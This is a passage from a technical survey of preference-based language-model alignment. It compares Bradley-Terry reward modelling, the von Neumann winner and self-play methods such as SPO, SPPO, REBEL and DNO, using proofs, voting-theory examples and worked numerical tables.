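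Human labels are scarcer than model calls. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that had ranked 130 language models from over 1.7 million comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but a typical preference dataset of $N$ responses has only $N/2$, because each response appears once. Reward models can work with fewer comparisons because they predict scores from features of the text, so a comparison between two responses also provides evidence about similar responses. The paper proves that the predictions converge on the true preference probabilities as data accumulate, provided that a true and sufficiently smooth reward exists. A preference model also shares evidence between similar texts, but it has to learn a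 function of two responses instead of one.

Pooling evidence also averages out mistakes. Swamy and colleagues randomly flipped a fraction of the preference labels in simulated control tasks and compared a learned reward with their own method, which used the noisy labels directly. Their method did about as well in some tasks and noticeably worse in others. They suspect the reward model did better in those tasks because it averaged out the noise, and they leave open whether their method would do as well with a learned preference model. With clean labels, their method matched or beat the reward model, even though a true reward had generated the preferences.

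### Getting the order right

Critics often object that Bradley-Terry predicts the wrong probabilities. Sun and colleagues reply that it doesn't need to predict them well. The purpose of a reward model is to identify good responses, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. They call this property order consistency and show that Bradley-Terry has it. So does an ordinary classifier trained to tell winning responses from losing ones, which they propose as a simpler alternative. (If opponents are random, a response's chance of winning is its Borda score, so the classifier should arrive at much the same order.)

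This argument is sound for best-of-$n$ sampling, where a system generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores matters. It is less convincing for policy training. The KL-penalised solution depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so stretching some gaps changes the trained policy even if the order stays the same.

The argument also holds only if a correct order exists. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a fixed true utility, and Zeng and colleagues list transitivity among the conditions for a reward function to represent preferences. Order consistency is therefore a good answer when preferences are transitive but have the wrong probabilities, but not when a population's preferences form a cycle, because then there is no true order to recover.

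Even where responses can be ranked consistently, the ranking can be a poor guide when two of them are nearly equal. Swamy and colleagues imagine two options, each preferred by half the population. A small estimation error gives one a slightly higher reward, and a policy that maximises reward then produces that option almost exclusively, leaving half the population dissatisfied. The KL penalty limits this effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.01 changes the odds of producing one option over the other by only about 10%. Moderate errors in the reward still have large effects, as noted earlier.

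### What a fixed reward misses, and whether refitting helps

Swamy and colleagues prove that there are preferences for which neither reward-based RLHF nor DPO finds the von Neumann winner. Their proof uses three responses, with these win probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **B** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The only von Neumann winner is the policy that chooses A and B with probability 5/12 each and C with probability 1/6. It wins exactly half the time against each response. The reference policy chooses each response with probability 1/3.

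Swamy and colleagues take the rewards fitted in RLHF to be 1 for B and 0 for A and C. The trained policy then gives A and C equal probabilities whatever the KL penalty, unlike the von Neumann winner. An exact Bradley-Terry fit gives A and C different rewards, since the Borda scores are 0.35 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.5 for C. But the trained policy still differs from the von Neumann winner, because with any finite penalty it gives B the most probability, then C, then A, whereas the von Neumann winner plays A as often as B and more often than C.

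The von Neumann winner never minimises the DPO loss, whatever the value of $\beta$, because the reference policy has a lower loss. The reference policy implies a probability of $1/2$ for every pair, so its loss is $\log 2$ per pair. The von Neumann winner plays A and B equally often, so it also implies a probability of $1/2$ for A against B, and its loss on that pair is the same. It also implies that A and B each beat C with the same probability $s > 1/2$. But A always loses to C, so its total loss on the two pairs involving C is $-\log s - \log(1-s)$, which exceeds the reference policy's $2\log 2$ because $s$ is not $1/2$.

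The theorem covers a reward that developers fit once. If they refit it on the current policy's responses, those responses become the opponents in the Borda score, so the reward ranks each response by its win rate against the current policy. Swamy and colleagues' method, SPO, uses the same win rate as its reward. They acknowledge the resemblance and suggest that standard RLHF or DPO might reach the von Neumann winner on average if run repeatedly on fresh samples with frequent enough updates.

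The experiment favoured the reward-based method by updating its reward model continuously during training. Freezing the reward model partway through consistently made the results worse, so refitting helps. But when the pooled preferences of three groups of raters formed a cycle over three options, the reward-based policy still typically ended up choosing one option, while SPO came very close to the von Neumann winner across a range of group sizes. One possible reason for the reward-based policy's result is that its reward model learned from stored samples, including some from earlier versions of the policy, so the policy was not compared only with its current version. Refitting this often also requires a steady supply of new labels, which is affordable when another model does the judging but much less so when people do.

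## The case for the von Neumann winner

SPO came close to the von Neumann winner in that experiment, which is an advantage only if the von Neumann winner is a good target. Its main attraction is that raters don't prefer any rival to it more than half the time. A Condorcet winner has the same property, so the von Neumann winner adds something only when no Condorcet winner exists.

### How often no response beats all the others

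Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how often that happens in a model of random preferences. They first prove that when there are no ties and no cycles, some reward always scores the winner of every contest above the loser, although it need not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. This is the converse of the earlier argument that no reward can do so when there is a cycle.

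It is enough to look for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

In the random model, each of $m$ raters has a complete and consistent ranking of $n$ responses. The simplest version, which voting theorists call impartial culture, makes every ranking equally likely. The more general Luce model gives response $i$ a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A rater draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. All raters share these weights, so their rankings differ only by chance.

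With three responses, cycles are uncommon. If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues also drew at random the share of a population that holds each ranking, and about 6% of the draws were cyclic. But the number of possible three-way cycles grows with the cube of $n$. For three or more raters, they prove that

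$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Under the Luce model the constants depend on the number of raters and on the range of the weights, which has to stay fixed as $n$ grows.

A cycle somewhere among the responses need not affect the choice of a winner. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the von Neumann winner always plays the fourth. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists is therefore more informative. Up to a constant and logarithmic factors, it shrinks like

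$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half the number of raters, rounded up. With three raters this is $n^{-1/2}$, and with five it is $n^{-2/3}$. For an even number of raters, or a very large odd number, it is about $n^{-1}$.

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose three raters rank 10,000 responses at random. A response is the Condorcet winner only if no rival ranks above it on at least two of the three lists. If about 100 rivals rank above it on each list, any two lists have about $100 \times 100 / 10{,}000 = 1$ of these rivals in common, so the response has some chance of being the winner. A response ranked much lower has almost no chance. Each response has a one-in-a-million probability of ranking in the top 100 on all three lists, so with 10,000 responses, a Condorcet winner exists on the order of 1% of the time.

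If no two responses tie, the von Neumann winner is a mixture of responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, because a single response that no rival beats must then beat every rival. Any mixture includes at least three responses, since if it had only two, one would beat the other and so would beat the mixture. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with many responses, Nash learning (the approach of Munos and colleagues, which aims at the von Neumann winner) will almost always mix, whereas fully optimised RLHF tends to collapse onto one response. They regard mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. The conclusion still holds if some raters rank the responses arbitrarily, as long as the raters who follow the Luce model make up more than a bare majority of the panel.

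### How far the random model resembles real raters

Under the Luce model, a rater prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward $\log \lambda_i$, so a scalar reward fits the population's pairwise preferences perfectly. Majority cycles arise in this model because the panel is small. As the panel grows with the responses fixed, the majority in each pair comes to favour the response with the larger weight, and the cycles disappear. If the weights are equal, cycles can persist, but the vote in every pair approaches an even split.

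Suppose one response has weight 100 and all its rivals have weight 1, so that a rater prefers it to any one rival 99% of the time. With three raters and 10 rivals, it is the Condorcet winner more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 rivals, this falls to about 29%, because each rater places about 100 rivals above it by chance, and it is no longer the Condorcet winner if two raters place the same rival above it. With seven raters and 10,000 rivals, it is again the Condorcet winner more than 99% of the time.

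Liu and colleagues can rightly reply that real panels are small and the supply of possible responses is practically unlimited. A method that treats a few raters' majorities as the truth will therefore certainly meet cycles. But these cycles are sampling noise, whereas more judgments from the same population would only confirm the cycles in Condorcet's paradox. A fitted reward averages out such noise, which is the right thing to do in this model. The theorems are therefore good evidence about small samples of rankings but weak evidence about a population's preferences.

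The model departs from real raters in other ways too. Its weights have fixed bounds, so new responses never become hopeless compared with the best one, whereas most possible texts are gibberish that every rater would reject. Real tastes also have structure that can prevent cycles at the top. For example, if raters differ only in their ideal answer length, and each prefers the answer closer to that ideal, then an answer of the median ideal length beats all others. But the model also leaves out groups with different values, which are the most plausible source of lasting cycles. It could therefore overstate or understate how often real preferences lack a Condorcet winner.

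### The von Neumann winner as a voting rule

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also argue for the von Neumann winner, based on its properties as a voting rule. The rule always selects a Condorcet winner when there is one, including any response that more than half the raters rank first. RLHF fails to select the Condorcet winner in the earlier example of the three colours.

That example also illustrates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that a choice between two options should not depend on a third. When red and blue are the only options, blue wins by three votes to two, so RLHF selects it and it is the von Neumann winner. Adding green changes no voter's preference between red and blue, yet RLHF switches to red, while blue remains the von Neumann winner. More generally, a winning mixture is still a von Neumann winner after the addition of a response that it beats or ties with,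 since the definition only requires it to win at least half the time against each rival.

The von Neumann winner is only partly independent of irrelevant alternatives. In the symmetric cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it gives each response a probability of one third. If C is removed, A gets all the probability. B goes from having the same probability as A to having none, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore claim the property only in a probabilistic sense.

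The property about merging groups of voters in Brandl and colleagues' characterisation, described earlier, follows from the definition. The merged group's win rates are weighted averages of the two groups' rates, so a lottery that wins at least half the time in both groups also does so in the merged one. The other property, about variants of one option, covers exact copies of a response, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery however close they are. Brandl and colleagues point out that no rule that selects options without randomising has both properties, which is perhaps the best argument from voting theory for choosing a distribution.

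The rule can also lower a response's probability when more raters prefer it, which few people would want. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, so that each response gets one third. If support for A over B rises to 70%, the probabilities become 25% for A, 25% for B and 50% for C. This makes strategic sense, because B is now a weaker opponent and C, which beats A, is a better choice, but it is hard to defend as a way of responding to what raters want.

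### How much average utility each method can lose

Winning contests is not the same as satisfying people. Gölz and colleagues therefore ask how much average utility a method can lose. In their model, each user has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,(u(x) - u(y)))$. Users have different utilities, so no single reward need fit them all. The constant $\eta$ measures how decisive they are. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, but Halpern and colleagues use $\eta$, which avoids confusion with the weight of the KL penalty.)

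The distortion of a method is the average utility of the best available policy divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, assuming unlimited data and the population for which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users can end up with half the average utility they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable. Let $\eta = 4.6$, so that a user with utility 1 for one response and 0 for another picks the worse of the two 1% of the time. Suppose about 19% of users have utility 1 for response A and 0 for everything else, while the other 81% have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for everything else. A wins 99% of its contests in the first group and about 39% in the second, which averages out at 50%. Every other contest is also even. The comparisons therefore contain no trace of which response is A, and with many responses a method would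 find it only by luck. Yet A has an average utility of 0.19 and the others only 0.08, a ratio of about 2.3. When each user supplies one comparison, the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, with many responses, is

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}},$$

which is about $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$ and 2.34 for $\eta = 4.6$. A method that tracked several choices by the same user might do better.

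The von Neumann winner achieves exactly this minimum, and the proof is short:

1. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $1/4$. Let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12)/\eta$ be its average slope between 0 and $\eta$, which is smaller.
2. For any one user, the probability of preferring $x$ to $y$, minus one half, is at most $\eta\,\big[\tfrac14 u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\big]$. If the user likes $x$ more, the steepest slope limits how far the probability can rise above one half. If the user likes $y$ more, the average slope sets the least it must fall below.
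3. Average over users, with $x$ drawn from the von Neumann winner and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The von Neumann winner wins at least half the time against every policy, including this one, so $0 \leq \eta\,\big[\tfrac14 U_{\text{vN}} - \ell\,U_{\text{best}}\big]$, where $U_{\text{vN}}$ and $U_{\text{best}}$ are the two average utilities.
4. Rearranging gives $U_{\text{best}}/U_{\text{vN}} \leq 1/(4\ell)$, which equals the expression above.

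Without a KL constraint, RLHF selects the Borda winner, which does well against the average opponent but may lose to the best policy. For reward-based training, the argument therefore has to compare the Borda winner with the average opponent, then the average opponent with the best response. This uses the inequality twice and squares the bound. DPO gives the same results as RLHF in this idealised setting.

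| Setting | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| **No KL constraint** | At least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| **With a KL constraint** | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| **With a KL constraint and correlated pairs** | No upper limit | About $\eta/2$ |

The exponential case works like the earlier example. There, 97% of users favoured A over B, but the fitted reward was higher for B because nearly all the comparisons were with C. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that example has $\eta = 5$, and average utility is 0.194 for A and 0.03 for B. A policy that starts from an even mix and moves to B instead of A therefore loses a factor of 6.5 in average utility. As $\eta$ grows, A's wins against C become exponentially rare, so an exponentially small minority in favour of B is enough to cause the same mistake, and B's average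 utility shrinks with that minority.

Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares A and B directly, and A wins. How often each pair appears in the data affects only the precision of each estimated win rate. RLHF does even worse when the two responses in a comparison are not independent draws. Chatbot Arena is a practical example, as it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often and ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry fit.

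This is the strongest theoretical argument for the von Neumann winner, and it holds even when preferences contain no cycles. But it has limits. Without a KL constraint, the factor of two between the methods holds for large $\eta$. At $\eta = 4.6$, RLHF's distortion is proven only to be above 2.34 and at most 5.5. These are also worst-case results, so a method with higher distortion could still do better on typical populations. The assumption of unlimited data is also generous to Nash learning, because Nash learning's error bound grows as the rarest response becomes rarer, and a real preference model must estimate the win rates of nearly all pairs from comparisons of other texts. Gölz and colleagues set that estimation problem aside by analysing one prompt at a time.

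The guarantee also depends on raters making mistakes, because how often they choose the worse option carries information about how much they care. More decisive raters provide less of this information. If raters picked the worst response over the best once in a thousand comparisons instead of once in a hundred, the guarantee would weaken from 2.34 to about 3.5. In the classical setting, where raters always choose what they prefer, even the best randomised rule can lose a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

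### What depends on the payoff

The game behind the von Neumann winner pays each player the probability of winning. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask what happens if it pays some function $\Psi$ of that probability instead. Assuming no ties, they find exact conditions for three properties:

| Property | Condition on $\Psi$ |
|---|---|
| **Chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one** | $\Psi(t) \geq \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t > \tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |
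| **Also mixes if there is no Condorcet winner** | In addition, $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \geq 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |
| **Uses only responses in the Smith set** | As in the first row, and $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ |

The conditions for mixing and for the Smith set assume that $\Psi$ has no jump at one half. The equality in the last row makes the game symmetric, so a gain for one response is an equal loss for its opponent.

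These results are reassuring about imperfect preference models, because their errors act like a distortion of the payoff. A model that predicts 90% where the truth is 60% still leads to the Condorcet winner, provided that it correctly predicts which answer the majority prefers in every pair. Staying inside the Smith set also requires the two predicted probabilities for a pair to sum to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models used in practice do not ensure this. For example, a judge model that favours whichever answer comes first can fail this requirement. Averaging its verdicts over both orders fixes the sum but requires a second call.

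The same results weaken the case for the von Neumann winner in particular. Many payoffs satisfy all the conditions, including the log-odds $\log(t/(1-t))$, which turns the game back into ordinary reward maximisation when Bradley-Terry holds. Another counts only the sign of each majority, and Shi and colleagues check it separately because it jumps at one half. These games can have different solutions, as we saw with the sign variant on the earlier five-response matrix. Under the log-odds payoff, response 5 in that matrix would beat the von Neumann winner, because its 97.5% win over response 1 gets so much weight. Choosing the Condorcet winner and staying in the Smith set are good reasons to play some symmetric game, but they don't determine which one. The distortion bound is a better reason for using the win probability itself.

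### A majority of 51%

Suppose a prompt asks for an opinion and has two possible answers, A and B, and 51% of raters prefer A. A is the Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner always gives A, and the 49% who prefer B never see it. A policy that gave A 51% of the time and B 49% of the time would win 49.5% of contests against the von Neumann winner, so dropping B gains only half a percentage point.

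Neither reward-based training nor the von Neumann winner has an inherent advantage in this case. A 51% preference for A corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 0.04. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, RLHF with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ gives A about 60% of the time, and with $\beta = 1$ it gives A exactly 51% of the time. It approaches always giving A only as the penalty goes to zero. Adding a KL penalty to the von Neumann winner's objective would also keep it from always choosing A.

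Shi and colleagues ask whether a different payoff could make the game's solution reproduce the population's shares of opinion, which they call preference matching. When Bradley-Terry holds, the target policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which is 51 to 49 in this example. They require the score for two different responses to be a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, since pairwise comparisons reveal only that ratio. The score for a response against itself must be constant, and neither rule may depend on the number of responses. They prove that no payoff meeting these conditions makes the target policy the game's only solution for every possible target, so no smooth $\Psi$ achieves preference matching.

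The proof uses the fact that if the target is the only solution, it must score equally well against every opponent. Moving a little probability from one response to another must then change all those scores by the same amount, and no single smooth function can satisfy this condition for all targets.

Matching the target policy becomes possible if the payoff may depend on the number of responses, $n$. Let response $i$ score $-\pi_j/\pi_i$ against a different response $j$, where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are their target probabilities, and let every response score $n - 1$ against itself. The target policy then scores $-(n - 1)\pi_j + (n - 1)\pi_j = 0$ against any response $j$. With two responses, this game does produce a 51 to 49 split. But for a language model, $n$ is the number of possible texts, which is enormous and unknown, and a payoff that rewards a response for being compared with itself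 has little to do with which response raters prefer. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier method achieves matching by slightly modifying the RLHF objective.

Defenders of the von Neumann winner can still point to cases without a Condorcet winner, where it does mix several responses. Even there, its probabilities don't follow the size of each group. Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. The preferences form a cycle, and the von Neumann winner gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. C, the favourite of the smallest group, therefore gets a larger share than B, the favourite of the 35% group.

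Small changes in the population can also have large effects. With groups of 49%, 26% and 25%, the von Neumann winner gives A 50%, B 2% and C 48%. If the first group grows to 51% and the others shrink to 25% and 24%, A gets 100%. So Liu and colleagues' claim that mixing preserves minority preferences is true only in a narrow sense. The policy stays mixed when no response beats all the others, but a minority's favourite may still get almost nothing, and a bare majority that agrees on its first choice can exclude every other view.

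## Self-play algorithms: SPO, SPPO and Direct Nash Optimization

Linear programming is practical only for a short list of responses, so researchers use self-play to train language models towards the von Neumann winner. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a judge compares them, and training raises the probability of those that win more often. The underlying theory is about learners that play the same game many times.

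### Why one learner is enough

Suppose that in each round $t$ a learner chooses a distribution $p_t$ over responses, and then finds out the loss $\ell_t(p)$ that any distribution $p$ would have given it. Its regret after $T$ rounds is the loss it has accumulated minus the loss of the best fixed distribution in hindsight:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(p_t) \;-\; \min_p \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(p).$$

Let $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$ be an upper bound on the regret that holds for every sequence of losses. An algorithm has no regret if $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Gradient descent is one such algorithm.

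When two no-regret learners play a zero-sum game against each other, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Applying this to preferences would mean training two models to beat each other. Swamy and colleagues object that such training is often unstable and that even storing two large models may be difficult, and they prove that the second model is unnecessary.

The argument uses the symmetry of the game. As before, let $V(w,u)$ be the expected score of distribution $w$ against $u$, on a scale from −1 to 1, so that $V(w,u) = -V(u,w)$. Two copies of the same algorithm start from the same distribution, $p_1 = q_1$. The first copy's loss for playing $p$ is $-V(p,q_1)$. The second copy's loss for playing $p$ is $V(p_1,p)$, which equals $-V(p,p_1)$. Since $p_1 = q_1$, these losses are identical, so both copies make the same update and start the second round with the same distribution.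 The same holds in every later round, so one learner playing against itself gives the same result as two.

A short calculation shows how close the average policy comes to the von Neumann winner:

1. In self-play, the loss is $\ell_t(p) = -V(p,p_t)$. Every distribution ties with itself, so the learner's own losses add up to zero.
2. Its regret is therefore $\max_p \sum_t V(p,p_t)$, the highest total score that any fixed rival could have made against the learner's successive policies.
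3. Since $V$ is linear, this total equals $T \cdot V(p,\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of the policies. No rival can therefore score more than $\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ against $\bar p$.

No rival beats the average policy more than $\tfrac12 + \mathrm{Reg}(T)/(2T)$ of the time. Swamy and colleagues state the result as a distance of at most $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$ from the winner, where distance is the sum of what each of the two players could gain by switching strategy.

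### The exponential update

Most self-play methods for language models try to imitate one particular no-regret algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997 under the name Hedge. Let $r_t(y)$ be the probability that response $y$ beats a response drawn from the current policy $\pi_t$. The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, r_t(y)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, r_t(y)}.$$

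The constant $\eta$ sets the step size, and the normaliser $Z_t$ makes the new probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as the exact solution of standard RLHF, with $\eta$ in place of $1/\beta$. But here the reward is the win rate against the current policy, so it changes every round. The KL penalty is also measured from the current policy instead of the original reference policy, so over many rounds the policy can move far from where it started.

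Take a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time. If the current policy plays them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then A's win rate is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.53$. One step with $\eta = 1$ gives:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Current probability** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Win rate against the current policy** | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.56 | |
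| **Probability × $e^{\text{win rate}}$** | 0.849 | 0.452 | 0.350 | 1.652 |
| **New probability** | 0.514 | 0.274 | 0.212 | 1 |

C's share grows by the largest factor because C beats A, the most common response. A's share also grows, although it is already above the one third it has in the von Neumann winner. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only the average policy, so the individual policies can keep circling the winner.

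The number of rounds also matters. Under the standard analysis of Hedge, with the best choice of $\eta$, a rival policy beats the average policy at most

$$\tfrac12 + \sqrt{\frac{D}{2T}}$$

of the time, where $D$ is the rival's KL divergence from the starting policy. A rival that plays only the best one in 22,000 of the starting policy's responses has a $D$ of about 10. Holding it to 51% takes 50,000 rounds. After three rounds, which is a common number in language-model experiments, the formula gives a limit above 100% and guarantees nothing. These are worst-case figures, so three rounds may still help a great deal in practice, but the theorem would not be the reason.

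Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate for easy cases. If one option beats all the others by more than a margin $\Delta$, and no contest among the others has a margin larger than $\Delta$, the error shrinks as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. But this bound also grows with the number of options, so it has little practical meaning for a language model.

### Win rate as a reward

Nobody can apply the exponential update to every possible text, so each method approximates it by training a network on samples. Swamy and colleagues' method, SPO, does this with ordinary reinforcement learning. It estimates a response's win rate by comparing it with other sampled responses, then uses this as the reward in an existing algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice in RLHF, with no other changes needed to the training code.

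For certain kinds of policy, the natural policy gradient algorithm performs the exponential update exactly, and PPO's designers intended PPO to approximate that algorithm with less computation. But the approximation is loose. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *REBEL* that PPO ignores further changes to a response's probability once it has moved outside a fixed range, which does not guarantee that the policy as a whole stays close to the previous one. SPO with PPO therefore loses the regret bound, which assumes small, exact steps. PPO also needs a lot of memory, because in standard RLHF it keeps four large models loaded: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic, which predicts how much reward to expect. SPO removes only the reward model, and usually needs a preference model in its place. Swamy and colleagues left applying SPO to language models for later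 work.

### Fitting each response's probability

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replaced reinforcement learning with regression. They developed their method independently and chose the same full name as SPO, so they abbreviate it to SPPO. Taking logarithms of the exponential update gives

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \eta\, r_t(y) - \log Z_t.$$

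If the right-hand side were known, a network could learn the new policy by least squares. The win rate is easy to estimate by sampling several responses and having a preference model compare them. The normaliser is harder, because it is an average over everything the policy might produce. Wu and colleagues replace $\log Z_t$ with $\eta/2$, which gives the SPPO loss:

$$L_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\left(r_t(y) - \tfrac12\right)\right)^2\right].$$

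A response that wins half its contests should keep its probability, and one that wins more than half should gain probability. Wu and colleagues justify the constant by supposing that one response in each pair always beats the other, and that either is equally likely to be the winner. With enough samples, every response then has a win rate of one half, and the normaliser is $e^{\eta/2}$.

The constant $\eta/2$ is also accurate in the example above, where it equals 0.5 and $\log Z_t = \log 1.652 = 0.502$. The targets for the log-ratios of A, B and C are 0.03, −0.09 and 0.06, and the probabilities they imply add up to 1.002 rather than 1. A policy's average win rate against itself is always one half, so $\log Z_t$ is never below $\eta/2$. For small $\eta$, it exceeds $\eta/2$ by about half of $\eta^2$ times the variance of the win rates.

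For large $\eta$ the approximation breaks down. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later refinement of SPPO, uses $\eta = 1000$. In the three-response example, $\log Z_t$ would then be 558, whereas the approximation gives 500. The exact update would put almost all the probability on C. The SPPO loss would instead set targets that multiply A's probability by $e^{30}$ and C's by $e^{60}$, which no distribution can match. Such targets only indicate a direction, and how far the policy moves presumably depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

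The direction is still sensible, because the log-ratio is zero at the start of a round, so the first gradient step is the same as in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with the win rate as the reward and one half as the baseline it has to exceed. Changing the baseline does not alter this step on average. Wu and colleagues describe SPPO as a "semi-online" policy gradient because it draws all its samples at the start of a round and doesn't refresh them as the policy changes.

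SPPO's convergence theorem applies to the loss with the true normaliser. Under the theorem, the average policy's distance from the von Neumann winner shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, provided that $\eta$ is also proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the network can represent every exact update (realisability). The practical algorithm uses a constant normaliser, a large $\eta$ and a handful of sampled rivals, each of which takes it outside the theorem.

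### Fitting the difference between two responses

Another way to deal with the normaliser is to cancel it, as DPO does, by subtracting one response's equation from another's. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, let

$$d_\pi = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad d^* = r_t(y) - r_t(y').$$

After an exact exponential update, $d_\pi = d^*$ for every pair. Gao and colleagues train the policy by minimising the squared error,

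$$L_{\text{REBEL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[(d_\pi - d^*)^2\right].$$

They derive REBEL for an ordinary fixed reward, and it extends to cyclic preferences by using the win rate as the reward. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, turn both differences into probabilities with the logistic function and use the cross-entropy between them:

$$L_{\text{DNO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(d^*) \log \sigma(d_\pi) + \sigma(-d^*) \log \sigma(-d_\pi)\right].$$

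(Their $\eta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) Both losses are smallest when $d_\pi = d^*$. For A and B in the example, $d^*$ is $0.53 - 0.41 = 0.12$, and the step in the table changes their log-probabilities by amounts that differ by exactly this much.

If the fit is exact for all pairs, either method reproduces the exponential update. When the differences between log-ratios equal $\eta$ times the differences between rewards, each log-ratio equals $\eta$ times the reward plus a constant shared by all responses. The new probabilities must sum to one, so this constant is $-\log Z_t$. The responses in each pair can come from any source that covers the relevant texts. Gao and colleagues allow one of them to come from an existing dataset, and Rosset and colleagues allow responses from a stronger model.

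Real training covers only a few pairs per prompt, and the cancellation then causes a problem. A loss that depends only on differences can stay the same whether both responses become more probable or less. Wu and colleagues say they avoid such a loss for this reason, citing earlier evidence that DPO lowers the probability of losing responses but barely changes that of winning ones.

The simplest case shows what their loss adds. Take a single pair in which one response is certain to win, and let $a$ and $b$ be the log-ratios of the winner and loser divided by $\eta$. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a squared-error relative of DPO, has the loss $(a-b-1)^2$. The SPPO loss, in the same units, is

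$$\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \left(b+\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac12 (a-b-1)^2 + \tfrac12 (a+b)^2.$$

The SPPO loss is therefore half the IPO loss plus a term that penalises moving both responses in the same direction. If training has lowered both probabilities, so that $a = -1$ and $b = -2$, the IPO loss is zero and training stops. The SPPO loss is 4.5 and pushes both back up. SPPO thus controls the level of each probability but needs an approximate normaliser. REBEL and DNO avoid the approximation, but the level then depends on how the network treats responses absent from its training data.

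### Improving on the previous policy

Rosset and colleagues prove two further results about the theoretical version of DNO. The first limits how far the learned policy can be from the exact update in a single round. It requires realisability, and the limit is useful only if the training pairs cover the responses that the updated policy would favour. The second is that each exact update beats the policy before it, by

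$$P(\pi_{t+1}, \pi_t) \;\geq\; \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t),$$

where $P(\pi_{t+1},\pi_t)$ is the new policy's win rate against the old one.

They call this monotonic improvement, but when preferences are cyclic, a policy can beat the previous one and still do worse against another rival. In the example, the new policy beats the old one 50.4% of the time, but a rival that always plays C beats the old policy 56% of the time and the new one 57.2% of the time. The new policy is therefore slightly worse by the standard of the von Neumann winner, which is how a policy fares against its strongest rival. Improvement over the previous policy is more reassuring when one response beats all others, because there is then no cycle among the top responses.

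### How practical DNO becomes iterative DPO

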